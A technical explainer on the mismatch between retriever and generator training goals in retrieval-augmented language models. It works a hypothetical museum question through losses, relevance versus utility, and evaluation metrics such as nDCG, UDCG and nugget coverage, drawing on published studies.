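# Retriever and generator objective mismatch in retrieval-augmented language models

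## What the retriever and the generator are each trained to do

A retrieval-augmented language model combines a retriever with a generator. The retriever scores the documents in a collection against a question and returns the highest-scoring passages. The generator is a language model that writes the answer from the question and those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The technique's main attraction is that the collection can include texts missing from the model's training data, such as this morning's news or a firm's private contracts, and an operator can update it without changing the model.

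Developers usually train the retriever and the generator for different goals. The retriever learns to give high scores to passages that match a question. The generator first learns to write probable text, then text that people rate highly. Neither goal requires the system to give a correct answer supported by the retrieved passages. So each part can do well on its own test while the system gives a wrong answer, or cites an irrelevant source for a right one.

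### One question from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, someone asks when a museum's new wing opened. Passage A repeats the question's words but contains no date. Passage B is about the architect and gives the opening date somewhere in the middle. Passage C gives the opening date of a wing at another museum.

Before any question arrives, developers split the documents into passages, run each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and store the vectors in an index. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) splits English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors. A retriever that works this way is called a dense retriever.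 Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reorders the top passages. Finally, the system puts the passages into the generator's prompt next to the question, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the default arrangement. The generator writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

For the museum question, suppose the numbers come out like this:

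| Passage | Content | Similarity score | Softmax share | Answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.10 |
| A | the question's words, no date | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| B | the date, in a text on the architect | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| C | the date of another museum's wing | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into shares of one (here they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). Answer likelihood is the probability the generator gives to the correct answer, given the question and any passages. The retriever ranks the only useful passage last, so the generator doesn't receive the date if the system sends it only the top one or two passages.

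Relevance is how well a passage matches the question's topic or contains its answer, as judged by a human assessor. Utility is how much a passage improves a given generator's answer over answering without it. Passage A is relevant by topic but has no utility, since the answer likelihood stays at 0.10. Passage C makes the answer worse. Both are distractors, which are passages close to the question in topic that do not contain the answer. Utility also depends on the generator. A generator that could already give the date without retrieval would gain almost nothing from passage B.

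The tutorial *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to William Cooper, who in 1971 separated a document's bearing on a subject from its usefulness to the person searching. Usefulness was hard to measure because it depended on what that person was trying to do. Topic match was much easier to annotate, so search researchers trained for that instead. A passage's usefulness to a generator is easier to measure, because anyone can run the generator with and without the passage and compare the answers. *LURE-RAG* (2026) and *Less is More for RAG* (2026) both start from the gap between a passage's relevance label and its effect on the generator.

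*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) traced the scores of two dense retrievers back to individual words. The results suggest that even these models, which are meant to match on more than shared words, select documents largely on keywords that also occur in the question. Passage A may therefore be more realistic than it looks.

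### The retriever's loss

Training adjusts a model so as to lower a number called the loss. For dense retrievers the standard choice is a contrastive loss, which *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives in its common form:

$$L_{\text{ret}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *q* is the question, *p*⁺ is a passage labeled positive, each *p*⁻ is a passage labeled negative, and *s* is the similarity score. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The fraction is the softmax probability of the positive passage, so the loss falls as that passage's score rises relative to the others.

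With τ set to 1, the loss in the museum example is about 1.7 if passage B is the positive and about 0.7 if passage A is, so a retriever with these scores looks better under the wrong label. Nothing in the formula favours the passage with the date, so anything the retriever learns about answers comes from the choice of positives and negatives.

Karpukhin and colleagues had human-marked passages for some of their training questions. For the rest they had only questions and answers, so they ranked passages with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and took the highest-ranked one containing the answer text as the positive example. If none of the top 100 passages contained it, they discarded the question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, using these passages instead of human-marked ones lowered retrieval accuracy by about one point. Containing the answer text is still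 only a proxy for relevance, because a passage can contain the right year, for example, and be about something else.

Later training recipes rely more on machine-made pairs. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write questions for existing documents, along with pairs for other matching tasks, for a total of about 150 million pairs. The second stage of training used about 12 million of these, chosen because their two vectors already had a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter is a sensible way to remove junk, but it also favours pairs whose two texts look alike. It could easily remove a question about a museum paired with a text about an architect.

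Most negatives come from the training batch itself. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions, and for each question the positives of the other 127 served as negatives. Most of these are easy to tell apart from the right passage, and the survey notes that easy negatives give a weak learning signal. So for each question they added a hard negative, a distractor that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. This raised the share of questions with an answer-bearing passage in the top five from 55.8% to 65.8%. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes the same setup, with a question, a positive, an optional hard negative and the rest of the batch.

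A high-scoring passage chosen as a hard negative may actually contain the answer, in which case training penalises a correct retrieval. The usual remedies filter out such passages, either by their scores or by checking whether they answer the question. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), on a retriever for images of document pages, keeps a candidate negative only if its score from an existing retrieval model is below 95% of the positive's. In the museum example, passage B is the positive and scores 1.0, so the cut-off is 0.95. The filter therefore discards passages A (2.0) and C (1.5) as suspected correct answers, although they are the two distractors that the retriever most needs to learn from. *PIXELRAG* (2026), which retrieves from screenshots of web pages, instead has a strong language model judge whether each candidate answers the question and drops only those that do. It would keep passages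 A and C as negatives, and training would raise passage B relative to them.

With good labels, contrastive training can teach a retriever to prefer passages that contain answers, not just passages on the same topic. But the retriever can't learn how the generator will use those passages, because the loss doesn't include the generator. With τ at 1, the downward push on each negative's score equals its softmax share, so passage A gets a push of 0.51 and passage C a push of 0.31, even though A is harmless and C halves the answer likelihood. Reranker training often leaves out the generator too. In the Qwen3 work, the reranker learns to output "yes" for a positive document and "no" for a negative one, and training doesn't use the generator's answer.

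This mismatch sometimes does little harm in practice. Karpukhin and colleagues found that higher retrieval accuracy typically led to better answers. On Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with their dense retriever raised exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, from 32.6% to 41.5%. On SQuAD, the dense retriever found fewer passages containing the answer than BM25 did, and the answers got worse too. But their answering component could only copy a span of text from a retrieved passage, so it failed whenever no passage contained the answer. A generator can answer from what it learned in training, or fail to use a good passage, and both weaken the link between retrieval accuracy and answer accuracy. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) still describes the usual retrieval objective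 as decoupled from whether the context helps the generator.

### The generator's loss

A language model learns first to predict the next token of ordinary text. In a retrieval-augmented system the same loss can take in a question *x* and a passage *z*, and for a target answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ it reads:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the generator assigns to the next correct token, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the answer, so the loss is the negative logarithm of that likelihood. In the museum example, the loss is about 2.3 with no passage, 0.2 with passage B and 3.0 with passage C.

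That rewards this generator for reading passage B. But another generator could have seen the date in its training data and given it a probability of 0.95 with no passage at all. Its loss would already be about 0.05, so reading the passage could barely lower it. The loss measures how probable the right words are, regardless of where the probability came from. Training can even push the generator to contradict its passages. If passage A is in the prompt and the correct date is the target, the only way to lower the loss is to produce a date that the prompt does not contain.

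Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a generator learned in training and can state without any passage. It is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues observed it when their system was writing a quiz clue about Hemingway. The system's dependence on particular retrieved documents faded after the first token of each book title. When they then gave the generator the words "The Sun" with no documents, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. On Natural Questions, the full system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, whereas a system that copies spans would score zero. This helps users who only want the right answer, but it makes the answer difficult to check, since the retrieved documents do not contain it.

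Developers train the generator further after next-token prediction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that continuing a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks, and they gave the classic account of this further training, which they used to build InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to tune the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

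This training does help the model keep to a given text. On tasks where the output should contain nothing absent from the input, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That is still a high rate, and such tasks were a small part of the training. Questions to answer from a supplied text made up only 2.6% of the prompts for the reward model. Those proportions date from 2022, and current mixtures may well differ. The more lasting problem is that the training rewards outputs that people like, and people do not check sources carefully.

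Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of this in *Search Arena*. They collected more than 12,000 votes from users who compared two anonymous answers from models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it in a sample of roughly 800 conversations. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and users may have been responding to something else that such answers share. But a reward model trained on such votes would probably give nearly as much credit for citing passage A as for citing passage B.

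An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support it and the generator produced it from them. If a generator recalls the museum's date from memory and cites passage B, the answer is correct and supported but not faithful, because the generator would have written the same thing without the passage. A faithful answer can also be false. If passage B had the date wrong, a faithful answer would repeat the error. Neither the next-token loss nor a preference reward contains a term for faithfulness.

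Randl and colleagues measured how far the generator's use of documents departs from the retriever's ranking, using three open-weight generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In some set-ups, the generator ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one within the top three for over 70% of questions. This figure counts every such disagreement, even when the generator is right to depart from the ranking, as it would be if it ignored passage A and used passage B.

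### Why developers train the parts separately

The practice of training the retriever and the generator separately is in large part inherited from earlier question-answering systems. *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the question-answering contests that the Text REtrieval Conference ran from 1999 to 2007. Most entrants built a chain of modules that analysed the question, retrieved text, extracted an answer and checked it. They worked on the steps before and after retrieval and treated the search engine as a black box that they could swap for another.

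There are also practical reasons to train the retriever and generator separately. Any change to the passage encoder makes every stored vector out of date. For their 21 million passages, Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the vectors and another 8.5 hours to build the index, which is too long to repeat after each training step. Lewis and colleagues trained parts of both components together in 2020, but they kept the passage encoder and the index fixed for this reason. Many generators today are commercial services whose owners do not release the weights, so system builders cannot update them. Builders can also keep a retriever trained on relevance when they switch generators. Zhang, Tang and colleagues warn that tuning a retriever for one model's utility may reduce transfer to others.

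Early results also favoured training the two components separately, which is the simpler design. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained the retriever and the answering component jointly on Natural Questions, exact-match accuracy was 39.8%, against 41.5% when they trained them separately. This 1.7-point difference is weak evidence about joint training in general, because it comes from one dataset, one joint method and an answering component that could only copy text.

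In newer, agentic systems, the generator writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning on the quality of the final answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues observe that the retriever stays fixed in most of these systems, and is often plain BM25. A generator trained this way might learn to search for the museum's architect after a first query returns only passages A and C. It would then find the date without any change to the scores that ranked passage B last.

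## Checking whether better retrieval scores mean better answers

The gap between relevance and utility matters in practice only if it makes answers worse. A fairly simple way to test this is to keep the generator fixed, change the passages, and record a retrieval score for each list of passages and a quality score for the resulting answer. The correlation between the two scores shows how well one predicts the other. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they rise together perfectly and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Pearson's *r* measures how well a straight line fits the scores, while Spearman's correlation compares only their rank orders.

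The result depends heavily on whether the tester compares questions or systems. A correlation across questions shows whether questions with better-ranked passages get better answers, which someone needs to know when deciding which individual answers to distrust. A correlation across systems uses averages over all questions and shows whether retrievers with higher average scores also lead to better answers on average, which is what someone choosing a retriever needs to know.

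### How nDCG works

The usual retrieval score in these tests is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). An assessor first grades each passage for relevance. The formula divides each grade by a discount that grows with rank, so a passage in first place counts in full, one in second place counts 63% and one in third place counts 50%. It adds up the results for the top *k* passages and divides by the total for the best possible order:

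$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i^{*}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the grade of the passage at rank *i*, and *g*ᵢ* is the grade at that rank in the best order.

The same ranking can get very different nDCG@3 scores depending on what the assessor counts as relevant. In the museum example, the retriever ranked the passages A, C, B. If the assessor gives a 1 only to passage B, which has the date, the sum is 0.5. The best order would put B first and reach 1, so nDCG@3 is 0.5. If the assessor grades by topic and also gives passage A a 1, the sum is 1.5 and the best possible sum is 1.63, so nDCG@3 is 0.92.

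The formula suits a person reading a page of search results. People start at the top and may stop at any point, so a passage further down is less useful to them. They can easily skip an irrelevant passage, so it scores zero rather than a negative number. Two other common metrics, mean reciprocal rank (MRR, based on the rank of the first relevant passage) and mean average precision (MAP), also give higher scores when relevant passages are near the top and subtract nothing for harmful ones.

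Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, argue that these assumptions fail for a language model, which takes in the whole prompt at once. They moved one relevant passage step by step through a list of irrelevant ones and had Qwen-2.5-7B answer 500 questions. Accuracy was highest with the relevant passage near the start or the end and dipped in the middle, while nDCG fell steadily as the passage moved down. Scoring every irrelevant passage as zero is also a problem, because replacing passage C with a harmless text would leave nDCG at 0.5, even though passage C on its own halves the answer likelihood.

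### Better rankers help, but nDCG predicts little for a single question

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, ran the test with human relevance judgments. They used 43 queries from 2019 and 54 from 2020 that the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) had prepared for a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The generator was a compressed version of Llama-3-8B. Its passages came either from BM25 or from MonoT5, a reranker that reordered BM25's top 100. The researchers defined the utility of a set of passages as the relative gain over answering without any:

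$$U = \frac{P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}}{P_{\text{without}}}$$

*P* is the quality of the answer. TREC had no reference answers for these queries, so the researchers measured quality by the answer's similarity to the closest relevant document. They calculated similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using vectors for their tokens.

Across questions, nDCG and utility had a small positive correlation, which shrank as the researchers raised the number of passages towards 15. Some questions had highly relevant passages and a poor result, but the researchers found no case where passages with low relevance brought a large gain. So in this setting, relevance looks close to necessary for a large gain, but not sufficient.

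The better ranker still gave better answers on average. On a larger set of 6,980 queries with sparser labels, five passages from BM25 raised answer quality by 6.2%, and five from MonoT5 by 9.4%. Tian and colleagues also gave the generator only passages that assessors had marked relevant. In most comparisons the result did not differ significantly from MonoT5's, so they conclude that further gains in relevance would bring little. That conclusion is shaky because a test on about 50 queries can easily miss a real difference. With 15 passages on the 2019 queries, for example, the gains were 12.0% for MonoT5 and 15.2% for the relevant-only set.

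Better ranking can improve answers even when the correlation across questions is small. Questions differ in how well the generator can answer them without retrieval, and perfect passages add nothing to an answer that was already good. This variation can hide the effect of ranking in a plot of individual questions, but it matters less in a comparison of two rankers on the same questions. The answer measure probably also hides some of the effect, because an answer with the wrong opening year would be almost as similar to the relevant document as one with the right year.

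*Less is More for RAG* reports a similar pattern using a different measure of answer quality, word overlap with a reference answer (F1). The correlation between nDCG and F1 was generally weak, and with five passages instead of one it could be negative, meaning that better-ranked passages accompanied worse answers. The paper suggests this happens because redundant or slightly conflicting passages spread the generator's probability over several possible answers.

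### Scoring passages by how the generator responds

Trappolini and colleagues replace the relevance grade with a measurement on the generator. They instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" when the context is insufficient, show it one passage at a time, and read off the probability of that reply. For a passage that does not contain the answer, a high chance of answering anyway is a bad sign. This gives the distracting effect of passage *p* on question *q*, a measure from earlier work by Amiraz and colleagues:

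$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - p(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Trappolini and colleagues extend this to all passages by adding a sign:

$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\bigl(1 - p(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)\bigr)$$

*R* is 1 if the passage contains the necessary information and −1 if it does not. In most experiments, another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned this label after seeing the reference answer.

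Distractors with a high distracting effect lower answer accuracy. On Natural Questions, the researchers put one relevant passage next to four distractors. Llama 70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly with weak distractors (a distracting effect below 0.2) and 83.5% with strong ones (above 0.8). The loss ranged from 5.1 points for Gemma 4B to 9.1 points for Qwen 7B. nDCG is identical in the two conditions, so a builder who tracks only nDCG would miss the drop.

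Their metric, UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), combines the passages in a list:

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{S^{+} + \gamma\, S^{-}}{k}\right)$$

Here *S*⁺ is the sum of the positive scores among the *k* passages, and *S*⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. The factor γ, which the researchers set to 1/3, is the weight given to distraction. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

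Suppose the museum passages score −0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.7 for C. The positive part is 0.8/3, or 0.27, and the negative part is −0.8/3 multiplied by a γ of 1/3, or −0.09. They add up to 0.18, and applying σ gives a UDCG of 0.54. If a harmless text with a score of −0.1 replaces passage C, UDCG rises to 0.56, but nDCG stays the same. These differences look small because UDCG can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73 with this γ. UDCG is useful for comparing lists of passages, but a single value means little on its own.

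To test the metric, the researchers built ten contexts per question, each with five passages drawn at random from the top 25. They ranked the contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. They computed the Spearman correlation between this ranking and each metric's ranking for six generators and five datasets.

The reported correlation is up to 36% higher for UDCG than for nDCG, but the average gain is smaller. Over the 30 combinations of generator and dataset in the results, the mean correlation is 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, a rise of about 18%. Plain precision, the share of passages in the list that are relevant, reaches 0.58 and beats nDCG in all 30 combinations. A builder can therefore get roughly a third of the improvement just by dropping the rank discount.

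A second version of UDCG learns a separate weight for each position in the prompt, and its mean correlation is also 0.64. This seems to conflict with the drop in accuracy when a relevant passage is in the middle. Trappolini and colleagues argue that position effects are strong in controlled experiments but marginal in realistic ones. However, when Tian and colleagues reversed the order of 15 passages, MonoT5's gain on the large query set fell from 9.2% to 6.1%. The results may differ because position matters more in longer prompts, as Trappolini and colleagues used only five passages in their main test.

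The researchers simulated a perfect reranker that picked the best five of 25 passages. With Llama 70B, picking by relevance label gave 78.4% correct and 9.5% wrong answers, while picking by the new score gave 80.2% correct and 3.0% wrong. Most of the benefit comes from wrong answers turning into abstentions, which is valuable in medicine or law but much less so in a product that has to answer every question.

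The set-up favours metrics built on relevance labels. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the context contained a relevant passage, so right answers from the generator's memory didn't count. Half of the contexts had no such passage, so no answer given with them could count as correct. The score also requires the generator's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The tests covered only English questions with a single checkable answer.

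### Coverage in long answers

A report on a broad topic needs many facts, so a retriever can fail by returning 20 good passages that all state the same one. nDCG would still give each passage full credit for its rank. *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics that account for repetition. These metrics rely on nuggets, the individual facts that a complete answer should contain. Subtopic recall is the share of nuggets that appear anywhere in the top passages. α-nDCG works like nDCG but gives less credit for a nugget that a higher-ranked passage has already supplied.

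The researchers combined each of five first-stage retrieval methods with one of two rerankers or none, which gave 15 retrieval stacks. They connected each stack to several pipelines, all with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as generator. The simplest pipeline searched once with the original query and wrote a report from the results. Others generated two or ten extra queries. The most complex one, built with the LangGraph toolkit, checked its results for gaps and searched again. The tasks were 19 report requests over news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian (NeuCLIR) and 55 English questions (RAG24). The researchers measured answer quality by nugget coverage, the share of nuggets that the answer contains with a citation to a supporting document.

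Across questions, the correlation between α-nDCG and nugget coverage ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, depending on task and pipeline. Ordinary nDCG with relevance labels had almost no correlation with coverage for the report requests (−0.02 to 0.14) and a reasonable one for the simpler questions (0.29 to 0.35). One very relevant document can often answer a simple question, which would explain the difference.

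On the report requests, α-nDCG correlated strongly with answer quality across systems in the single-search pipeline (0.81). The correlation fell to 0.49 with two extra queries and to 0.29 in the iterative pipeline, where the generator writes its own follow-up queries and can make up for a weak retriever or fail to benefit from a strong one. In that pipeline, plain BM25 and one of the strongest stacks both led to a nugget coverage of 0.490, although their α-nDCG scores were 0.35 and 0.65.

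Samuel and colleagues recommend coverage metrics over relevance metrics. Their results support this across questions, but not clearly across systems. In the single-search pipeline on the report requests, relevance-based nDCG had a correlation of 0.85, slightly above α-nDCG, and on the English questions it matched or beat α-nDCG in all three pipelines tested. With only 15 stacks, a correlation below about 0.5 is not reliably different from zero, so small differences between metrics are not meaningful here.

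The method is also partly circular because, for the English questions, the same type of Llama model that wrote the answers also judged which documents contained which nuggets. Compared with TREC's human relevance labels, its judgments had a precision of 69% and a recall of 90%.

A video task gave the opposite result for coverage. Across ten retrieval stacks, better retrieval correlated with more factual articles (about 0.65) but with lower coverage (−0.58 for α-nDCG). The researchers suggest that the generator's existing knowledge already included these major news events, and that it used the videos mainly to verify that knowledge. Coverage varied only between 86.6% and 90.9%, so the negative correlation reflects small differences.

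### Whether the studies disagree

| Study | What the correlation compares | Measure of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Different questions, one ranker at a time | Similarity to a relevant document, relative to no passages | Small and positive for nDCG, shrinking with more passages |
| Trappolini and colleagues | Different sets of passages for one question | Correct, abstained or wrong | 0.54 for nDCG, 0.64 for UDCG |
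| Samuel and colleagues | Different questions and stacks together | Share of expected facts, with citations | 0.26 to 0.56 for α-nDCG |
| Samuel and colleagues | Averages of 15 stacks | Share of expected facts, with citations | 0.81 for α-nDCG with one search, 0.29 with repeated searches (report requests) |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from these differences in design. Samuel and colleagues found both weak and strong correlations in their own data. For the report requests in the single-search pipeline, relevance-based nDCG correlates with coverage at 0.14 across questions and at 0.85 across systems. Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern. MonoT5 beat BM25 on average, but nDCG was of little use for predicting results on individual questions. Neither study supports the claim that retrieval quality doesn't matter or the use of nDCG to predict whether a particular answer is good.

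How the answer is measured explains another part. Nugget coverage rises when a fact appears and does not fall when a false statement appears next to it. If a report gave the museum's opening date and also presented the date from passage C as a second phase of the same project, its coverage would still be perfect. A study that uses this measure can hardly detect harm from distractors, and accounting for that harm is the main thing UDCG adds. So the results of Samuel and colleagues are not evidence that distractors are harmless.

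### A passage can be useful to one generator and useless to another

All these metrics except UDCG give a list of passages the same score whichever generator reads it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether that is justified. They define the utility of passage *d* for language model *L* on question *q* as the change in accuracy that the passage brings:

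$$u(d; L, q) = \text{Acc}(L(q,d)) - \text{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing))$$

The symbol ∅ means the model gets no passage. An answer counts as accurate if it contains a reference answer. A passage is useful if *u* is above zero, which happens only when the model's answer is accurate with the passage but not without it.

The researchers collected the useful passages for four models and compared them with other evidence. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, in percent:

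| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 retrieved passages | 58.1 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Passages chosen by people | 70.5 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| The model's own useful passages | 80.3 | 78.6 | 82.2 |

Each model did best with its own useful passages. Human-chosen passages generally came second, and another model's useful passages did worse. Qwen3-8B scored 55.0% with the retrieved passages that were useful to Llama, lower than with all 20 retrieved passages. On average, only about half of the human-chosen passages on Natural Questions counted as useful to a given model. The useful ones tended to have lower perplexity, meaning their text was more predictable to the model. The researchers take this as a sign that some passages are easier for a particular model to read.

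No real system should expect to reach the top figures, because the researchers selected the passages by checking the model's answers against the reference, then measured accuracy with the same check. Some of the poor transfer between models also reflects differences in what they remember, rather than in how well they read. If Llama can answer a question from memory, no passage counts as useful to it, so its set for that question is empty. Qwen3-8B, which knows fewer answers, then gets no passage. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap this explains.

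The result for human-chosen passages may be the most practical one for evaluation. Llama scored about 12 points higher on Natural Questions with these passages than with the top 20 retrieved passages, and choosing them did not require any knowledge of the generator. Relevance labels are still a reasonable default for a builder who expects to change generators often.

### Selecting useful passages without knowing the answer

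A live system has no reference answers, so it cannot compute this utility. One alternative is to ask the generator to select the useful passages. Zhang, Bi and colleagues tried this on six datasets, and the gains were small. When each model used only the passages it had selected instead of all 20, overall accuracy rose from 58.6% to 59.5% for Llama and from 59.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-8B. Weaker models often did better with passages that a stronger model had selected. The models apparently selected passages that looked generally helpful and had little ability to identify what information they themselves lacked.

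Information gain pruning, the method that *Less is More for RAG* proposes, looks at the generator's uncertainty instead. The system lets the generator answer once without passages and once with each candidate passage. At every token it takes the *K* most probable options and computes their entropy *H*, which is high when the probability is spread out and low when one option dominates. Dividing by log *K* and averaging over the *T* tokens of the answer gives a normalised uncertainty (NU) between 0 and 1. The information gain (IG) of passage *d* is the drop in that uncertainty:

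$$\text{NU} = \frac{1}{T \log K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t \qquad \text{IG}(d) = \text{NU}(q) - \text{NU}(q \mid d)$$

The system ranks passages by information gain and discards those below a threshold before filling the prompt. In a test with several passages per question, this raised average F1 by about 12 to 20% relative to using the retriever's order, with 76 to 79% fewer tokens in the final prompt. Most of the benefit came from discarding passages rather than reordering them. The token figure leaves out the trial answers for each candidate passage, so it overstates the savings in total computation.

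The method's weakness is that it measures the generator's certainty rather than its accuracy. Suppose the generator initially splits its probability evenly between two opening years, so that the uncertainty at that token is 1 (with *K* set to 2). A passage that shifts the split to 90% and 10% lowers the uncertainty to 0.47, a gain of 0.53. The gain is the same if the favoured year is wrong. Passage C could therefore pass the filter easily, because it gives a clear date for another museum's wing. UDCG would penalise it, but only because someone has already labelled it as irrelevant.

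### Better retrieval scores and no better answers: a case from AI policy

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a question-answering system over 947 AI policy documents. They trained an existing retriever further on policy questions with a contrastive loss and paired it with Mistral-7B. The best version of the retriever raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.64 to 0.75 on 50 test queries, but answer accuracy on 300 separate questions fell from 0.605 to 0.580, about the same as without retrieval (0.581). With a version of Mistral they had trained on human preferences, accuracy fell from 0.601 to 0.559.

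These drops are small for 300 questions and could be chance, so the safer reading is that the new retriever brought no visible improvement. Whether retrieval itself improved depends on how many results are counted. All three retrained versions found more of the relevant passages in the top five but fewer in the top 20, where recall fell from 0.59 to between 0.48 and 0.51. A generator that needed several passages could have lost as much as it gained.

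Mathur and colleagues also read through failures. Some questions concerned recent policies missing from the collection, and the retriever returned older, related documents that the generator treated as evidence. In other cases the passages came from the wrong country, because governments reuse each other's terminology. The researchers say that stronger retrieval sometimes made such wrong answers more confident, but they give only examples, not a count. Both problems resemble passage C, a close match that answers a different question. Improving similarity scores can't supply a missing document, and may lead the retriever to return a more convincing substitute.

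The generator mattered far more than the retriever in this study. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without retrieval or web search. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter generator would probably have helped more than tuning the retriever, at least for questions about published policy.

### Choosing a metric

Before choosing a metric, it is worth measuring how much better retrieval could help. A builder can run a few hundred real questions through the generator without passages, with the current retriever's passages, and with only passages that people have picked as containing the answer. In the experiments with Llama 3.1-8B, human-chosen passages beat retrieved ones by 12 points on Natural Questions but by only 2 points on TriviaQA. The model could already answer three quarters of the TriviaQA questions from memory, so tuning a retriever for questions like these would be mostly wasted effort.

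For short factual questions, precision over the passages that enter the prompt is a better starting point than nDCG, and it needs no access to the generator. UDCG is worth the extra work if the generator's probabilities are available and the system is allowed to decline to answer. For reports and other long answers, subtopic recall or α-nDCG fits better, provided someone has listed the facts that a good answer should contain. Long answers also need a separate check for false statements. In pipelines that search repeatedly, retrieval scores predict answer quality so poorly that the final answers have to be tested directly.

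The cut-off *k* should match the number of passages that the generator receives. A retriever can improve at rank 5 and get worse at rank 20, as in the policy study, and a score at the wrong depth will not show this. A new generator also needs a new test, because passages can add less when the generator has a stronger memory.

A builder should be suspicious of a metric when retrieval scores improve over several versions but accuracy stays flat, or when wrong answers increase while nDCG stays constant. The second pattern suggests that the new retriever brings in stronger distractors. If the generator correctly answers many questions without a relevant passage in the prompt, it is relying on what it learned in training, so accuracy is a poor measure of the retriever. Another warning sign is confident answers to questions that the collection cannot answer. To test for this, the builder can remove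 the relevant documents from the index, ask the questions again, and count how often the system still gives an answer.

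## Testing what the generator does when a passage contradicts its memory

Even a perfect retriever can't guarantee a correct answer, because the generator may ignore the passage and give the answer it learned in training. It may also abandon a correct answer because a passage contains an error. A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage contradicts another passage or the generator's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Researchers usually create these conflicts on purpose and count how often the generator gives each answer.

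### The procedure

The tester first asks a question without any passage and records the answer. Suppose the generator says that a museum's new wing opened in 2014. The tester then adds a passage that gives 2017 and asks again. If the answer is still 2014, the generator followed its memory, and if it is 2017, the generator followed the passage. The tester counts all other responses separately, including refusals, statements of uncertainty and answers that match neither year.

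Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised the counts in a memorisation ratio that later studies adopted:

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here *f*ₘ is how often the generator follows memory and *f*꜀ is how often it follows the passage. If the generator follows memory on 30 questions out of 100 and the passage on 50, the ratio is 0.375. The ratio leaves out the other 20 questions, so a generator with 3 memory answers, 5 passage answers and 92 refusals would get the same score.

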